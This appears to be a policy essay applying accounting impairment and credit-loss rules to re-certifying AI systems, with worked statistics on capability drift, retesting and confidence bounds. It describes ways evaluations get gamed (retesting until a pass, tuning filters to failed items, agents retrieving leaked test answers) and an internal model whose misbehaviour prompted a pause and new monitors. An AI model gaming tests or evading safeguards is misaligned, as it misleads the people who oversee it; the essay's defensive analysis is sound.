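A machine costs 1,000 and depreciates by 100 a year over ten years. After four years its carrying amount is 600, and the company writes it down to 300. Depreciation then falls to 50 a year, so two years later the carrying amount is 200. If the recoverable amount is now 450, the company raises the carrying amount only to 400, which is what it would have been without the loss, and reports a gain of 200.

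An American company that had written the same machine down to 300 would leave it at 200. KPMG explains that the reduced amount becomes the asset's new cost, and the company cannot reverse the loss while it holds and uses the asset.

Even under international rules, a company may not reverse an impairment loss just because time has passed. The present value of a future payment rises as its date approaches, but the asset has not become more productive.

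The IASB's predecessor heard arguments on both sides before it allowed companies to reverse impairment losses. Opponents said reversals would make profits more volatile, let managers smooth their results and require costly follow-up checks. The predecessor body thought a ban could also lead to abuse, because a company might record an excessive loss in one year so that lower depreciation would raise its profits in later years.

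### Applying these rules to a repaired system

The American rule, applied strictly, would make every restriction on an AI system permanent. The rule is simple and hard to manipulate. But the IASB's reason for never reversing a goodwill loss is weaker for AI systems, because a developer can often measure a repair's effect by switching the repair off. The reason is stronger if the developer has retrained the whole model, because the retrained model is partly a new system and the old evidence may no longer describe it.

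A permanent ban could also make developers slower to admit failure. *Attribution Locus and the Timeliness of Long-lived Asset Write-downs* (2025) argues that managers have more reason to delay a write-down when readers are likely to blame it on the managers' decisions. A failed safety test usually invites the same kind of blame, and a permanent ban would give developers another reason to delay admitting it.

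Some experimental evidence is consistent with this. Trottier and Gordon (2018), in *Students as Surrogates for Managers*, describe an earlier experiment by Trottier in which 118 Canadian managers read about a fictional manager who had found a probable loss on an asset, then rated how likely he was to record it. In some versions he had a bonus plan, and in some the company could reverse the loss later. Participants thought a bonus made him less likely to record the loss, but only when it couldn't be reversed. Trottier and Gordon repeated the experiment with 103 business students and reached the same conclusion. Both groups were predicting someone else's behaviour, and only 7.8 per cent of the managers invited took part.

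The prospect of a reversal may also affect how managers judge evidence. *Do regulatory requirements influence managers' information processing bias in impairment decisions?* reports an experiment in which managers evaluated information about a loss without bias when the loss was reversible. The rules did not change the bias in how they searched for information, so a developer would still need compulsory tests even if it expected a fair chance for its approval to be restored.

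A permanent ban on re-approval could also discourage repairs. Rennekamp, Rupar and Seybert (2015), in *Impaired Judgment*, asked participants to act as the chief executive of an electronics company with a badly impaired division. Those responsible for recording the loss invested more in the division when the loss was reversible. Investing more is not always wise, since a failing division may not be worth the money. But a developer that can never regain approval has little commercial reason to repair a system that people still use under restrictions.

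Making approval easy to restore also carries risks. Chen, Zhao and Wang (2009), in *Regulatory Incentives for Earnings Management through Asset Impairment Reversals in China*, found that companies reversed impairment losses to avoid having their shares suspended or removed from the stock exchange. Good internal and external monitoring limited the practice. An AI developer whose product is off the market has a similar incentive to find a favourable result.

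The simplest way to get a passing score after a failure is to repeat the test. Suppose the limit is 10 per cent and the system's true rate of success on dangerous tasks is 12 per cent. On a fresh set of 200 tasks, it has about a one-in-six chance of scoring below 10 per cent by luck. If the developer can try five times, the chance of passing at least once is almost 60 per cent. Requiring the upper end of the confidence interval to fall below the limit would cut the chance of passing on a single attempt to well under 1 per cent.

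Tuning the system to the failed test is harder to detect. Suppose the system completes 30 of 200 dangerous tasks, and the developer trains a filter on those 30. The filter blocks 28 of them, so the score falls from 15 per cent to 1 per cent. On 200 new tasks, the system would again complete 30 without the filter, and the filter blocks only four of these. The real rate is therefore 13 per cent, which is still over the limit.

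Anthropic's figure of over 99 per cent for Fable 5 also concerns a technique that its new classifier was designed to block. The figure is good evidence that the company closed a known gap, but much weaker evidence about how well the classifier would handle the next technique.

### Approval on fresh evidence

A regulator can avoid both extremes by never reviving the old approval but always allowing the developer to apply for a new one. The developer should have to meet these conditions:

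- **An identified change.** The developer must explain what caused the failure and what it changed. A better score or a quiet year is not enough.
- **New tests.** The system must pass the test it failed and also tests that nobody used in the repair. The reviewer should choose these and keep them secret until the developer has finished its work.
- **A check for side effects.** The reviewer should retest any other claim that the repair could affect, since retraining a model to refuse one kind of request may change how it handles others.
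- **A ceiling.** The system can regain no more than the permissions it would have had without the failure. If it had approval for 10,000 users until December, a repair in September cannot extend the approval to 50,000 users or into the following year. That would need a full new safety case.
- **A gradual return.** The developer should restore access in steps and watch for new failures at each one.

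OpenAI followed part of this procedure with the internal model that posted the training method. The company paused access after limited use revealed failures that its tests had missed. It then built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can pause the session.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited internal access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

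The pause and the gradual return are good models for other developers. OpenAI found that improving the model's results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use, which suggests that the repair was not merely tuned to those tests. But the replay covered only situations where the company already knew of a failure. Evidence about unfamiliar situations came mostly from use after access resumed. Hidden tests by an outside reviewer could have provided some of that evidence earlier.

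The main objection to these conditions is the work and delay they impose. Skilled people need time to write new tests, and the reviewer can use each hidden task only once or twice before developers learn what it contains. Meanwhile, harmless users have to wait. A large company may cope with this more easily than a small one, so the rule could favour the companies whose failures would affect the most people.

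When approval can be restored depends partly on the developer, which decides when to apply. International accounting rules require a company to check every reporting period for signs that an impaired asset has recovered value. A regulator need not investigate every restricted system each year, because a developer that wants its approval back can pay for the tests.

A more thorough repair also takes fewer tasks to verify. With a limit of 10 per cent, a system that fails every new task needs only 35 tasks to bring the upper end of its interval below the limit. A system that completes 5 per cent of the tasks needs about 140, and one that completes 8 per cent needs about 865. A test of 35 tasks would cover few kinds of attack, so the reviewer might accept it for a return to a small group of known customers but ask for several hundred tasks before a return to the general public.

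## Ways to record change in both directions

Goodwill is unusual in accounting because companies record only declines in its value after an acquisition. For buildings, clean-up obligations and bank loans, international rules allow or require companies to record improvements as well as declines. The IASB has also considered a goodwill test that would count earlier gains. A regulator could borrow from any of these methods to avoid the faults of one-way recording.

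### The headroom approach

An ordinary impairment test compares a unit's recoverable amount with its carrying amount. The headroom approach first adds the headroom from the previous test to the carrying amount, so a unit passes only if it has kept its earlier surplus:

loss = the larger of zero and (carrying amount + headroom at the last test − recoverable amount)

A discussion paper from the IFRS Foundation (2020), the IASB's parent body, gives the example of a unit with a carrying amount of 625 and a recoverable amount of 730, so its headroom is 105. A year later the two amounts are 610 and 695. The existing test shows no loss, because 695 is more than 610. The headroom approach adds the earlier headroom to the new carrying amount before comparing, which gives a loss of 20 (610 + 105 − 695).

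The same calculation works for a safety margin. In the earlier example of a filter that attackers learned to bypass, the margin rose from 5 points at approval to 15 at the first test, then fell to 6 at the second. The headroom approach gives a loss of 9 points at the second test because the starting figure now includes the first year's gain.

In the accounting example, the IASB still had to decide how much of the 20 to charge to the purchased goodwill, which stood at 100, and how much to the unrecorded headroom of 105. It considered three rules:

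- split the loss in proportion, which puts about 10 on the goodwill;
- charge all 20 to the goodwill;
- charge all 20 to the goodwill unless the company can show that something else caused the fall.

### Why the IASB did not adopt it

Any of these rules can give a misleading answer. Suppose the whole fall came from land that the company owned before the purchase. A proportional split would still write off about 10 of goodwill that had lost no value. Or suppose the purchased business beats the buyer's original expectations for several years and then falls back to meeting them. A write-off would suggest that the purchase had failed when it was going to plan. The third rule could prevent such mistakes, but only if the company knew why the value fell, which is doubtful except in simple cases, according to the IFRS Foundation's paper.

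The approach would not end shielding either. If the purchased business lost 50 in a year when the rest of the unit gained 50, the headroom would stay the same and the company would report no loss.

It would also take more work than it seems to. The only extra figure is last year's headroom, but a company may not have calculated it precisely, because the existing test lets the company stop once it knows that the unit passes. A company that regroups its units would need further estimates.

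The IASB (2024) said it left the approach out of its proposals because some shielding would remain, some of the losses would be hard to understand, and the test would become more costly and complex. Most people who had commented on the discussion paper agreed. Others suggested different tests, which the board also rejected, for reasons including cost, arbitrary division of losses and conflict with the basic principles of IAS 36. It concluded that it could not design a significantly more effective test at a reasonable cost.

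According to the IASB staff paper *Project objective and approach* (2025), one respondent regretted the loss of the headroom approach, and a group of securities regulators wanted the board to spend more time looking for a better test. The staff replied that the board had already considered every argument offered.

Besides making smaller changes to the test, the IASB is relying on disclosure. A company would state its goals for an important purchase and later report whether it was meeting them. These reports would show good progress as well as bad, without changing any carrying amount. In May 2026 the IASB tentatively decided that the benefits of these disclosures would justify their costs.

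### Whether the same judgement holds for AI

Much of the IASB's case rests on the difficulty of separating purchased goodwill from goodwill a company built up itself, which the company must do because it has to charge a loss to particular assets. An AI developer has no comparable balance to protect, so if the margin has fallen by 9 points, the regulator can respond to the full 9-point fall.

The objection about shielding does apply to AI, though less so if the developer keeps a separate margin for each claim.

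Cost is also a serious objection, because a developer needs two accurate measurements to record a fall in the margin. Chance affects both measurements, so even if nothing has changed, nearly half of all retests on fresh tasks will show some fall. The developer should therefore record every change but treat a fall as a loss only if it is so large that it is unlikely to result from chance. At each retest, the developer still has to show separately that the system is within its limit.

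The benefits also differ. The IASB weighed the cost to companies against better information for investors, who often know about a failing purchase before the write-off appears. People whom an attacker might harm with an AI system have no comparable warning. A cost that is unreasonable for goodwill could be reasonable for a system that might help someone attack a power grid.

There is some evidence that falling headroom is informative. American rules do not require companies to consider it, but Beatty and colleagues found that companies were significantly more likely to record a goodwill impairment when the excess of market value over book value had shrunk than when it had grown. This held whether companies had one reporting unit or several. The reason may be that companies with shrinking headroom are more likely to have run out of it somewhere, so the finding does not prove that an early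 fall predicts later trouble.

An IASB decision supports keeping a full series of measurements. In 2020 the IASB planned to stop requiring a calculation every year unless there were signs of a loss. It abandoned the plan partly because auditors and regulators would find it harder to judge a company's assumptions without figures from earlier years. A reviewer of an AI system would have the same difficulty with a record that contained only passes.

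On balance, the IASB's conclusion gives good reason to expect extra cost and some remaining shielding, but it does not give an AI regulator a strong reason to ignore changes in the margin.

### Three methods already in use

**Revaluation of property.** Under IAS 16, the international standard for property and equipment, a company may choose to carry a class of assets, such as all its land and buildings, at fair value and update the figure regularly. Gains normally go into a reserve and do not count as profit. Later falls use up that asset's reserve before they reduce profit. Leaving depreciation aside, if a building goes from 500 to 600 and then to 470:

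+100 to the reserve, then −100 from the reserve and −30 from profit

The company must revalue the whole class, so it cannot pick only the buildings that have gained value. Keeping gains out of profit is like recording an AI system's larger margin without letting the developer use it up elsewhere.

**Clean-up obligations.** Under IAS 37, the standard for uncertain liabilities, a mine owner must re-estimate the cost of restoring the site at every reporting date. If the estimate rises from 500 to 620 and then falls to 560, the obligation changes as follows:

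500 + 120 − 60 = 560

Under a related interpretation, IFRIC 1, the company generally adds these changes to the cost of the mine or subtracts them from it, so they affect profit gradually. The liability is the closest accounting match for an inability argument. It measures a burden, so a rise is bad news, and the company must record it immediately.

In November 2024 the IASB issued a proposal that covers, among other things, the rate at which a company discounts an obligation such as a future clean-up. According to *Provisions*, a project page from EFRAG, the European Commission's adviser on accounting standards, one question is whether the rate should reflect the company's own credit risk. A payment of 100 due in ten years counts as 74 at 3 per cent but only 46 at 8 per cent, so a company with poor credit could report a smaller obligation for the same clean-up. A regulator should not let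 an AI developer's estimate of future harm shrink because the developer might be unable to pay for it.

**Expected credit losses.** Banks used to wait for evidence that a loss had occurred before recording it, and after the 2008 financial crisis many critics said this was too late. Under the present standard, IFRS 9, a bank sets aside an allowance from the day it makes a loan. At first the allowance covers only defaults that might happen in the next 12 months. If the risk of default has risen significantly since the loan began, the allowance must cover the rest of the loan's life.

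Suppose a bank lends 1,000 and would lose 40 per cent of it in a default. The chance of default in the next year is 1 per cent. Later the risk rises, and the chance of default over the remaining life of the loan is 15 per cent. Without discounting, the allowance goes from 4 to 60:

1,000 × 40% × 1% = 4, then 1,000 × 40% × 15% = 60

The borrower may not have missed a single payment. If the risk later falls back far enough, the bank returns to the 12-month figure.

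The table gives a proposed use for each of the four methods. None of them would discover drift without a suitable test.

| Method | Drift it would record best | Main cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Headroom approach | A safeguard that improves and then weakens, whether through an update or new attack techniques | A precise measurement each time, even for a system that passes easily |
| Revaluation | Stronger tests, because a new method would apply to every similar system at once | Retesting a whole class of systems when one result looks wrong |
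| Clean-up obligations | Falling prices and better public tools, because both raise the expected harm | An estimate of expected harm, which few developers can make reliably |
| Staged credit losses | Gradual growth in users, permissions and ability before the system crosses a limit | Extra tests and forecasts for systems that still pass |

The staged method seems the most useful for re-certification because it responds before a failure and does not require putting a price on harm. In the first stage, a developer would have to show that each claim should hold until the next test. If the risk had risen significantly since approval, the developer would have to show that each claim should hold for the rest of the time the system is in use, and to test more often.

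In the earlier example, an assistant went from 14 practice tasks to 18 in a year, against a limit of 20. Under a staged rule, the rise of 4 would move it to the second stage, which uses a forecast. At the same rate, the assistant would reach the limit in six months, so the developer would have to add a safeguard or narrow the approval now.

The rule's weak point is that banks have to judge whether credit risk has risen "significantly". IFRS 9 limits their discretion by presuming that it has once a payment is more than 30 days late, unless the bank can show otherwise. A regulator of AI would need a similar backstop, such as presuming that a rise in risk is significant if it uses up half of the original margin.

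### The Evidence Validity Register

The accounting methods start from a new measurement of the asset or obligation, but it is also possible to start from the change in the system and identify the evidence it affects. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes an Evidence Validity Register with an entry for each piece of evidence behind an approval. Each entry lists the exact configuration the developer tested, the conditions, the date, the owner and the uncertainty of the result. It also includes a review deadline and may include an expiry date. An approval must not run past the expiry date of any evidence it depends on.

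The developer declares which components each piece of evidence depends on, such as the model, a tool or a permission, and how strongly. When a component changes, the required response depends on the size of the change and the strength of the dependency. Srivastava offers these defaults as an illustration:

| Evidence depends on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
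| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| To a relevant degree | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripherally | No effect | No effect | Review |

In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence marked for a retest can support the existing approval until a set deadline, but the developer cannot use it to justify wider access. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported counts as unresolved. Srivastava does not allow full deployment while a claim about severe or irreversible harm is unresolved.

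A major update that makes the model better at its job invalidates the same evidence as one that makes it worse, so a developer cannot skip a retest by calling the update an improvement. This corrects the main fault of the impairment model. But the register depends on somebody entering the change, and no component of the system changes when an outsider publishes better scaffolding or computing becomes cheaper. Unless the developer had listed such events as triggers, only the review and expiry dates would prompt a reassessment.

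Srivastava demonstrates the method on an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. Testers force the agent to request refunds above its limit and count how many go through. None of the first 25 attempts succeeds, but the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval is 13.7 per cent. The developer had set a maximum of 10 per cent in advance, so the claim stays unresolved. The developer then adds a separate check on the server, and an independent team makes 60 attempts, none of which succeeds. The upper end falls to 6.0 per cent and the claim passes. A later major update to the model would invalidate this evidence and return the claim to unresolved.

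Nobody has reported a trial of the register on a deployed system. A short script recalculates the invented example, which shows only that the rules produce definite answers. Srivastava has published seven hypotheses for others to test but has not yet tested any of them. One concerns whether teams can keep such records at an acceptable cost.

### The continuous-evolution pattern

Lee and colleagues offer a ready-made argument for a system that keeps changing, which they call the continuous-evolution pattern. Its top claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after a particular update. The developer supports this with:

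- a formal procedure for making updates and reversing them;
- a comparison that finds no statistically significant deterioration from the previous version or an alternative system;
- safety performance indicators that stay within limits set in advance;
- a record of who approved the update and on what evidence.

An indicator might be the weekly share of harmful requests that get past a filter. Because the developer ties each indicator to a claim, a reading outside the limits also shows which claim in the safety case is in doubt. A yearly test could take much longer to reveal the same problem.

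The comparison needs two changes before a regulator could rely on it. "Deterioration" must include a rise in dangerous capability, or the comparison will miss it, just as an impairment test misses a rise in an asset's value. The developer should also have to compare each update with earlier versions of the same system. If it could choose a less safe competitor instead, an update that made its system worse might still pass.

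Lee and colleagues' case study applies a different pattern to a pilot system in which an AI model replaces one of the two people who score bids for government contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, inconsistency averaged 2.8 per cent when a person worked with the model and 3.0 per cent when two people worked together. Both were below the 5 per cent limit. The study compares the two ways of scoring on one occasion and includes no update. The continuous-evolution pattern therefore has no published result from a deployed system either.

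### Periodic review in the nuclear industry

Nuclear operators have far more experience of keeping a safety case up to date. British operators adopted safety cases in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). The Office for Nuclear Regulation now attaches standard conditions to each site licence, two of which are directly relevant to re-certification.

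Condition 15 requires the operator to make arrangements for reviewing and reassessing its safety cases periodically and systematically. In practice, operators usually carry out a full review every ten years. Between reviews, Condition 22 requires the operator to control any modification to existing plant that may affect safety, and to classify modifications by their importance to safety. The regulator can also require its agreement before the work begins. Srivastava's classification of changes as patches, minor changes or major changes follows the same principle.

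In a ten-year review, the operator checks whether the plant still matches its original safety case, compares it with modern standards, considers ageing and experience from other sites, and looks for reasonably practicable improvements. An unchanged plant can fall short because engineers have learned more since it opened. Impairment testing has no equivalent, since a company compares its asset with a figure from its own books. Applying the ten-year review's principle to AI would mean testing a three-year-old system with current methods and against current limits.

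The ten-year review interval for reactors is much too long for an AI system. A reactor ages slowly and its operator controls almost every change to it, whereas outsiders can improve an AI model within hours. The way reactor reviews divide the work is more useful than the interval. They combine a thorough review on a fixed date with a proportionate check of each change in between.

A long history also doesn't prove that the method works. Habli and colleagues report critics' complaint that no robust evidence shows safety cases are effective as a form of regulation, and say that industries adopt them largely because they seem sensible. They also cite the review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, which warned of "paper safety".

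### Objections to continuous updating

A developer that checks its system often will get many false alarms. Suppose it reads 20 indicators every week, and each reading has a 1 per cent chance of crossing its limit when nothing is wrong. It will get about ten false alarms a year. If the system has one real problem a year, more than nine in ten alarms will be false, and staff may start to ignore the alarms.

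The developer could wait for a second bad reading before acting. If the readings were independent, this would cut false alarms to about one every ten years, but it would delay the response to a real problem by a week. The GPT-4o episode took less than a week, so the most serious indicators need an immediate response. For the others, the first response can be mild. When a loan becomes riskier, a bank sets aside more money but does not demand repayment. A developer could likewise begin with a retest and leave the system running.

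Reviewers may also become overloaded. Lee and colleagues list too much evidence as one of the main obstacles to safety cases that developers update continuously. They suggest that language models could draft the changes, but say people would still need to review the drafts because the models struggle with accuracy and traceable evidence.

One of Srivastava's two answers to this is to retest only what a change affects. In the refund example, four possible changes and four pieces of evidence make 16 combinations, of which only four require new tests and two require a review. These numbers are based on invented dependencies, and a developer could avoid work by describing every dependency as peripheral. An independent reviewer should therefore approve the descriptions and occasionally retest evidence that a change supposedly did not affect.

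The other answer is to rank the work by the harm at stake. In Srivastava's illustrative timetable, people review the most urgent signals every week and the least urgent once a year. Anything the staff don't have time to review keeps its priority and goes on a list for managers, and part of the budget goes to random checks. Srivastava also counts human supervision as a safeguard only if the developer has measured it by planting known errors among the reviewers' work at a realistic workload. This test would show whether the reviewers were already fatigued.

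The most serious objection is that many small changes can add up to a large one, as in OpenAI's sycophantic update. Srivastava acknowledges that the register does not account for accumulated patches and advises each organisation to set a limit on cumulative change.

Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss a gradual decline in safety. Suppose 8 per cent of harmful requests succeed at approval, and each update adds one percentage point. With 200 fresh requests per version, the comparison has only about a 5 per cent chance of finding a significant rise after the first update. After six updates, the rate is 14 per cent, and all six have probably passed.

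It is better to compare each update with the approved version, as a bank compares a loan's current risk with its risk on the day the loan began. Even so, this comparison would detect the rise from 8 to 14 per cent only about half the time. A test against the limit detects the rise sooner. If the upper end of the confidence interval must stay below a limit of 15 per cent, a typical result fails at the third update, when the true rate is 11 per cent. The developer should therefore run both comparisons and check the result against the limit after each update.

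Frequent updating can also blur responsibility, because a safety case may change every week without anyone deciding again whether to approve it. Srivastava's rules address this by separating the record from the approval. When evidence behind an approval becomes invalid or needs a retest, the person who gave the approval has to review it, and renewal requires a new approval with its own expiry date. Yearly re-certification would still be necessary, but the decision-maker would have a year of recorded changes to examine.

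## A two-year worked example

The choice of testing rule can determine whether a developer finds a breach months early or months late. In this invented example, a safety case claims that a model can solve at most 20 per cent of the tasks in a dangerous line of work. The evidence comes from 200 proxies, harmless stand-ins for the real tasks. At release the model solves 16 of them, or 8 per cent.

The model's weights then stay the same, but new tools raise the true rate by 0.75 percentage points a month, so the rate reaches the limit in month 16. The developer knows only its test results. The table shows the expected result of each test, rounded to whole tasks, and the upper end of its 95 per cent Wilson interval.

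| Month | True rate | Tasks solved out of 200 | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 16 | 12.6% |
| 3 | 10.25% | 21 | 15.5% |
| 6 | 12.5% | 25 | 17.8% |
| 9 | 14.75% | 30 | 20.6% |
| 12 | 17.0% | 34 | 22.8% |
| 15 | 19.25% | 39 | 25.5% |
| 18 | 21.5% | 43 | 27.7% |
| 21 | 23.75% | 48 | 30.4% |
| 24 | 26.0% | 52 | 32.5% |

### Four testing rules

A yearly test of the measured rate most closely resembles an impairment test. The system passes in month 12, when the rate is 17 per cent, and fails in month 24, when the rate is 26 per cent and has been over the limit for eight months.

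In one of their examples, Lee and colleagues compare the measured figure with the threshold, and an organisation accepts a system because its estimated risk score of 0.18 is below 0.25. They also list confidence bounds among the tools for a safety case. If the score meant that the system had solved 18 of 100 tasks, its upper confidence bound would be 0.27, and the system would fail a stricter test that compared this bound with the threshold.

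Levy and Perl (2026) propose the stricter kind in *Bounding the Black Box*. A public authority first sets an acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs it applies to. A statistical tool then calculates an upper bound on the system's true failure rate, and a later test against the same limit and input range confirms or invalidates the certificate. Their tool covers random faults but not deliberate attacks, so a regulator of dangerous capabilities could use the same rule but would need other tests.

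The upper bound makes a large difference in the invented case. The last column of the next table accounts for chance, assuming the developer uses new tasks each time.

| Rule | First failure with average luck | Compared with the crossing in month 16 | Chance of a failure before the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly, measured rate | Month 24 | 8 months late | 11% |
| Yearly, upper bound | Month 12 | 4 months early | 85% |
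| Quarterly, measured rate | Month 18 | 2 months late | 44% |
| Quarterly, upper bound | Month 9 | 7 months early | Over 99% |

Testing quarterly instead of yearly brings the failure forward by six months when the test uses the measured rate and by three when it uses the upper bound. Using the upper bound to allow for error brings the failure forward by twelve months with yearly tests and by nine with quarterly ones. Allowing for error therefore has a larger effect than testing more often, and it requires no extra computing.

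The extra tests may still be affordable. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK AI Security Institute reports an average cost of about $10 a run for cyber tasks with a generous limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, one attempt at each of 200 tasks costs $2,000, so eight quarterly tests cost $16,000 and two yearly tests cost $4,000. Staff time would probably cost much more.

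### Separate allowances for error and drift

The yearly test on the upper bound gives less protection than it seems to. It catches the problem in month 12 only because the test is small, and a larger, more precise test would catch it later. With 1,000 tasks, a measured rate of 17 per cent has an upper bound of 19.5 per cent, so the system would pass in month 12, cross the limit in month 16 and fail in month 24, eight months late.

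The larger test is correct about month 12, when the system really is within its limit. But the upper bound allows for error on the day of the test and makes no allowance for what happens afterwards. The developer still has to match the interval to the margin, here by adding the drift it expects before the next test:

upper bound + (monthly drift × months to the next test) ≤ limit

In month 12 the larger test gives 19.5 + (0.75 × 12) = 28.5 per cent, so the developer could not have another full year. At release there is no measured drift, so the first interval must be based on experience with similar systems.

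Larger tests work well with a quarterly schedule. With 1,000 tasks, the system passes in months 9 and 12 and fails in month 15, one month before the crossing. Harmless users keep the system six months longer than with 200 tasks.

### Luck and false failures

With 200 tasks, the system fails the upper-bound rule if it solves 29 (14.5 per cent) or more. A stable system with a true rate of 12 per cent is well within the 20 per cent limit, but it has about a one-in-six chance of solving that many by luck. Over two years, it has a 30 per cent chance of failing at least once if tested yearly and a 76 per cent chance if tested quarterly.

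A regulator should therefore treat the first failure of the upper-bound rule as a lack of proof that the system is safe. If the measured rate is below 20 per cent, a reasonable first step is to stop any expansion of access and run a larger test. In month 9 of the invented case, when the measured rate is 15 per cent, a test of about 250 tasks would have been enough to pass. In month 12, when the rate is 17 per cent, the developer would need almost 700.

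The developer must fix the size of the larger test before starting it. Otherwise, the developer could keep adding tasks and stop as soon as the bound fell below 20 per cent. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that ordinary confidence intervals are valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. It recommends "anytime-valid" methods for continuous monitoring, which limit the chance of error however often someone looks at the results. However, these methods usually give wider intervals.

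### What the trend adds

All the rules so far compare one result with the limit. A developer that also records the trend can predict when the rate will cross the limit. By month 6 the rate has risen from 8 to 12.5 per cent, or 0.75 points a month. At that pace it will rise the remaining 7.5 points to the limit in ten months. That puts the crossing in month 16, three months before the strictest of the four rules produces a failure.

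The prediction is correct, but the developer has little reason to trust it yet. The standard error of the difference between two tests on separate tasks is:

√(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 200 + 0.125 × 0.875 ÷ 200) = 3.0 percentage points

The rise of 4.5 points is about 1.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in seven. The results are consistent with anything from a slight fall to a rise of 1.7 points a month. By month 9 the measured rise is 7 points, or about 2.2 standard errors, which most researchers would call significant.

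Even these figures may understate the uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors reported in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60 per cent too small. If that applied here, the rise in month 9 would be only about one standard error. As a useful check, the paper's method compares two samples from the same unchanged model to see how much they differ.

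A developer can also add up small rises that mean little on their own. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* gives the formula for a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, chart, and that paper (2024) describes a common alarm level of four standard deviations. For upward drift from a starting rate of 8 per cent, the running total *S* after each result *x* is:

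S = the larger of zero and (previous S + x − 8 − k)

The allowance *k* stops small fluctuations from accumulating. With *k* at 1 point and the alarm at 7.7, the quarterly totals are 1.25, 4.75 and 10.5, so the alarm comes in month 9, no earlier than under the upper-bound rule. With monthly tests it would come in month 6. In a study of escalator maintenance, *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) reports an alarm by the 16th observation, while a chart that evaluated each reading separately detected no change. A lower alarm level would give an earlier warning but more false alarms.

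The trend is most useful to a developer with the weakest rule. In month 12, the yearly test on the measured rate passes at 17 per cent. But the rate has risen 9 points since release, or about 2.7 standard errors, and at that pace it will use up the remaining 3-point margin in four months. Anyone who saw both results would order another test before month 16, but an impairment test would record two passes and give no reason to test again for a year.

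### Using the same tasks again

The developer can get a clearer trend by reusing the original 200 tasks than by drawing 200 new ones. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to an exam, where a gap between two candidates' scores means more if both answered the same questions.

Suppose that in month 6 the model solves 14 tasks that it failed at release and fails 5 that it solved then. That takes the total from 16 to 25. The other 181 tasks show no change, so the comparison depends on the 19 that do:

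(gains − losses) ÷ √(gains + losses) = (14 − 5) ÷ √19 = 2.1 standard errors

The figure was 1.5 with fresh tasks. With 11 gains and 2 losses, the total would be the same but the figure would be 2.5. Some losses are normal when the model itself changes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the task set.

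Repeating each task also helps, because a model may solve it on one attempt and fail it on the next. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with 198 tasks. Going from one attempt per task to ten reduces the smallest change that the test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting, from 13.2 points to 7.5. The example assumes that the tasks vary widely in difficulty and that the average score is 50 per cent. The figures would differ for a low-scoring model, but a rise of 4.5 points could still be hard to detect.

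The baseline should list which tasks the model solved, because none of this analysis is possible if the developer keeps only the totals. *The Moving Target* (2026) tracked successive versions of chat models on a fixed sample of 200 items per test but did not keep the result for each item, so nobody can reanalyse its figures this way.

Reuse has several risks:

- **The same bad luck every time.** If the original 200 tasks are unusually hard for the model, every later test will understate its ability. The high chance of detection with quarterly tests depended on fresh tasks.
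- **Leaked answers.** Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, found that AI agents with web access sometimes retrieved published test questions and their answers, which inflated scores by up to 4 per cent. A false rise of four points would look like five months of drift.
- **Training to the test.** A developer could teach the model to refuse these particular tasks.
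- **Fixed wording.** *The Wording Effect* (2026) describes cases in which a model fails a problem as written but solves a version with the same meaning and answer. A test that never changes its wording could miss such an ability for years.
- **An old token limit.** AISI estimated how quickly the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete was growing. The trend was about 60 per cent steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million, so a developer that repeats the old test exactly may underestimate drift.

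The developer would do better to run two tests than to reword the old tasks, because several versions of one task do not count as separate tasks. This doubles the number of runs, but the original 200 tasks, kept private, would show the trend, and 200 new ones from the reviewer would show whether the system is within its limit.

### A repair in month 9

Under the quarterly rule with the upper bound, the system fails in month 9, when the model solves 30 of 200. The developer finds that one new tool accounts for much of the rise and removes it. The model then solves 20 of 200, or 10 per cent, with an upper bound of 14.9 per cent.

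Approval should return only if these are new tasks that the reviewer kept secret during the repair. In that case the result is strong evidence, because a system with a true rate of 20 per cent would do that well in fewer than one in a thousand tests.

The fall from 30 to 20 is much weaker evidence that removing the tool caused the improvement, because with separate sets of tasks it is only about 1.5 standard errors. The reviewer should run the new tasks both with and without the tool. If the model solves 12 tasks only with the tool and 2 only without it, the difference is about 2.7 standard errors, and removing the tool probably contributed to the improvement.

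Approval can then return in steps, provided the repair has caused no other problems, but it should not last a year because other tools may continue to improve. If drift continued at 0.75 points a month, the upper bound of 14.9 per cent would reach the limit in less than seven months. A sensible decision would be to approve the system for six months and test it again after three. With average luck, it would pass that test with about 25 tasks and narrowly fail the next with 29, unless the developer had also slowed the drift.

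### A jump between tests

A variant of this case has no steady drift. The model solves 16 of 200 tasks at every test up to month 12. The upper bound is 12.6 per cent, the trend is flat and the system passes under all four rules. In month 13 the true rate jumps to 30 per cent.

A quarterly test finds the breach after two months and a yearly test after eleven. Neither the upper bound nor the trend can give an earlier warning, because nothing in the earlier results points to a jump. AISI gives a realistic example of how one could happen, in which a model solves 5 per cent of tasks with 2 million tokens but might solve 30 per cent with 50 million.

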